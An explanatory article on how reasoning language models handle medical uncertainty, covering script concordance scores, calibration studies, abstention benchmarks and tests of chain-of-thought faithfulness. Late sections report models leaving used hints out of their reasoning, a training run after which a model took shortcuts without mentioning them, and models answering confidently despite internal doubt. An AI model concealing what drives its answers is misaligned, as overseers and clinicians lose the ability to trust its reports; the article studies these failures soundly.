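Doctors rarely get all the facts at once, so part of good judgement is changing one's mind by the right amount when new facts arrive. Script concordance tests measure this. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact, and the test-taker judges how that fact changes the likelihood that it is right. For example, a doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung might find that the patient's calves are not swollen, which makes a clot slightly less likely but doesn't rule it out.

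The usual answer scale has five ratings, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The credit for each rating depends on how many experts on a panel chose it. If nine of 15 experts chose −1, three chose 0 and three chose −2, then −1 earns full credit, 0 and −2 each earn a third, and the other ratings earn nothing. An expert who sometimes disagrees with the majority therefore scores below 100%.

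McCoy and colleagues published a test of 750 such questions in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The questions came from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, which makes it less likely that models had seen them in training. The researchers compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores:

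| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (reasoning) | 52.1% |

The reasoning models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The same models do much better on licensing questions. R1, for instance, got over 90% of Bedi and colleagues' unaltered MedQA questions right.

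The models tuned for reasoning chose the strongest ratings too often and failed to recognise when a new fact should make no difference. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to work step by step might make it less flexible under uncertainty. The scores only partly support this, because three of the four reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o but o3 did better. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered only four models, and GPT-4o came first, so readers at the time could reasonably have concluded that reasoning hurt. The later o3 result weakened that conclusion. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports another explanation from McCoy for some of the overconfidence, which is that tuning meant to make models more helpful can also make them too sure.

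Some of the loss is probably an answer-format effect. In the lung clot example, a model that answers −2 gets the direction right but earns only a third of the credit. If it did this consistently, a tester could recover many of the lost points by shrinking its ratings, without improving its medical judgment. That correction would not help a model that treats an irrelevant detail as important, and this error is more worrying in a clinic, where most details are irrelevant.

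These are also different models, so their scores can't show whether reasoning causes the extreme ratings.

### Stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

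Here $N$ is the number of answers, and $n_m$, $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the size, accuracy and average confidence of group $m$. If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right, its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$.

A low ECE isn't enough to make confidence useful. A model that gets 80% of its answers right and always states 80% has an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means stated confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

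#### Tests that favour reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same underlying models on six question sets. The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because on one set of factual questions GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%) but had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

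The study's comparison of Qwen3 with thinking on and off is hard to trust, because all 16 figures printed for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical to those for QwQ, a different model. One set is probably a copying error. This comparison should have been the study's most direct evidence, since the researchers could turn thinking on and off in the same model.

The researchers also found that answer options can make ordinary models look better at judging their own accuracy. These models tended to state 95% confidence if the answer they had worked out was among the options. If it wasn't, which in effect revealed a mistake, they picked the closest option and stated 85%. A patient's question comes with no options to reveal mistakes, so confidence measured on a multiple-choice exam may be a poor guide to confidence in open-ended advice.

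LifeEval, a test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), has no answer options. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. Five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six others, although the two groups' guesses were about equally good. DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.124 for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model.

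That is strong evidence for this kind of question, but a model that remembers a life table can calculate the answer, and it has no similar way to check whether it has read an unusual rash correctly. Across all six of the study's question sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, with the worst overconfidence on hard questions. The researchers also excluded 54 replies in which a model hedged with words like "maybe", because their scoring method could not handle them, although those replies might have been the most useful in a clinic.

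#### Tests that don't

On the orthopaedic questions, extended thinking did not clearly improve or worsen Claude Opus 4's calibration. Its ECE was slightly higher with thinking (0.040) than without (0.023), though the margins of error overlap. Its Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and correctness on each question, was better with thinking (0.094) than without (0.115).

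The same study shows that ECE can be misleading on its own. O3 had an ECE of 0.18, almost as bad as GPT-4's 0.21, but it answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. Even if o3 had claimed certainty on every answer, overconfidence could have contributed only about 0.06 to its ECE. Most of its calibration error must therefore come from underconfidence, whereas GPT-4 was badly overconfident. Underconfidence is a much smaller problem because it wastes a doctor's time on unnecessary checks.

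Accuracy also distorts newer medical results. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions. A model that always claimed 100% confidence would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so the last column is a useful baseline.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
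| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Gemini's stated confidence was hardly better calibrated than if it had claimed certainty on every question. GPT-5 had half the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-4o, but a good part of that improvement came from making fewer mistakes. Calibration also varied by subject, with an average ECE of 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

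*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) varied the thinking budget of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model read 300 statements from UN climate reports and rated the scientists' confidence in each, from low to very high. It overstated their confidence by 6% with no thinking and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task about whether substances cause cancer, the overstatement rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

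This is good evidence that a longer chain can push a model towards stronger claims about science, which matters if a patient asks whether something causes cancer. But the model was estimating the experts' confidence, whereas calibration usually concerns a model's estimate of its own chance of being right, so the result is compatible with that of Yoon and colleagues. Lacombe and colleagues also found that web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, and they recommend better retrieval over longer reasoning. The reports print the scientists' confidence directly after each statement, so a model with web access could look up the answer.

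*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges missed it far too often at every level of reasoning effort. More effort made the ranges wider, but not enough for a significant improvement.

#### Confidence from repeated answers

A tester can measure a model's confidence without asking for it, either by reading the probability the model assigns to its answer or by running the model several times and counting how often the answers agree. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared these methods in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually made the probabilities less reliable, in one case raising the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.047 to 0.200. But it made agreement between runs a better guide to correctness in all 16 comparisons.

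The first result occurs because a reasoning model has often already written its answer in its chain of thought before giving it as the final answer. It is then nearly certain to repeat that answer, whether or not it's right. Agreement between separate runs doesn't have this problem, since each run starts again from the question.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that an answer is right if every run makes the same mistake. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement to measure models' confidence on medical problems where the habitual answer is wrong. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident, and several smaller models were even more overconfident.

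### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models abstain when given unanswerable questions, using more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, so a good reply asks for it. Other questions rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows.

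To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two models with their versions from before reasoning training. One was a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the other was s1.1, which is based on Qwen2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training also made the models more accurate on answerable questions. When a question left out necessary facts, the models often made them up and solved the resulting problem.

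Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The likely cause is that training rewards only right answers, never abstention, and uses only problems that have solutions, so the model learns to answer as if a solution always exists. In Tülu 3, a family of models with published versions from each stage of training, abstention dropped after the stage that rewarded checkable answers, which supports this explanation.

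The 24% comes from only two fairly small models, both trained by imitating written reasoning. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort levels were mixed. A small Llama model judged whether each reply counted as abstaining and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. On MediQ, a set of medical cases, the tested models almost never abstained, with or without reasoning, so the problem there isn't specific to reasoning models.

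Reasoning can also improve abstention. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks about videos, thinking raised one model's rate of correct abstention by 4 to 13 points and lowered another's. In CLEAR, instructions to write out reasoning slightly increased correct refusals on medical questions. How developers train a model to reason probably matters more than whether it reasons. Kirichenko and colleagues also improved abstention in both kinds of model with a system prompt that described when not to answer. A hospital or law firm can write such a prompt itself.

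A model that fails to abstain may still have detected that the question was unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues read the chains of thought as well as the answers and found more expressions of doubt in the chains, followed by definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally detect that a problem can't be solved but fail to decline it. A user who sees only the final answer would not learn of the doubt.

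### Testing the text with a hint

A model's written reasoning can look convincing without having caused its answer. Researchers test for this by asking a question twice, first without and then with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes from B to C, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

When measuring how often a model mentions a hint it used, we need to exclude answers that would have changed without the hint. If 100 answers move to the hinted option but 20 would have moved there by chance, a model that mentions the hint 40 times does so in about half of the 80 cases where the hint changed the answer, not 40%. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.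 Both models are old now, and newer ones may mention hints more often, but the test shows that a long, careful explanation can leave out what decided the answer.

The closest medical evidence is *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, which edited facts about the patient instead of adding a hint and found that the chain of thought often didn't reflect the change. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, found remarkably few studies of how the models reach their answers, as opposed to how often they are right.

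The written steps can still affect a model's confidence, even when they don't change its answer. Yoon and colleagues interrupted a model at each point in its chain of thought and made it answer immediately. In the example they print, about a figure in ancient Athens, the answer stayed the same throughout, but the stated confidence rose when the model checked a fact and fell when it considered an alternative. Removing such checks and alternatives from the chains made calibration worse.

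Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop in open discussion didn't mean that the model took fewer shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

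### What a professional can learn from the steps

Reading the steps is a good way to find mistakes that can be checked. In the warfarin case, a doctor can see whether the steps use the current INR of 6.8 or last month's 2.4, and whether they mention the antibiotic. A lawyer can look up each case the model cites, and an accountant can repeat the arithmetic. These checks work even if the steps had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, because they only test whether what is written is correct.

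Doubt in the text is harder to use. It's worth reading for because it may reveal a missing fact that the final answer ignores. But when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubt in the chain as abstaining, they got more false alarms, especially from s1.1, which is trained in a way that encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found, across 15,282 chains from 15 models, that reasoning training makes models express uncertainty more often, but that these expressions often don't predict whether the answer is right, or even accompany correct answers less often. Calibrated confidence was one of the best signs of a correct answer.

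The written steps can't rule out other influences on the answer. If a doctor writes "I think this is a drug interaction" and the model's response supports that with three paragraphs of pharmacology, the doctor can't tell from those paragraphs whether the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion. It's better to ask again in a new conversation without the suggestion, ideally more than once, and see whether the answer changes.
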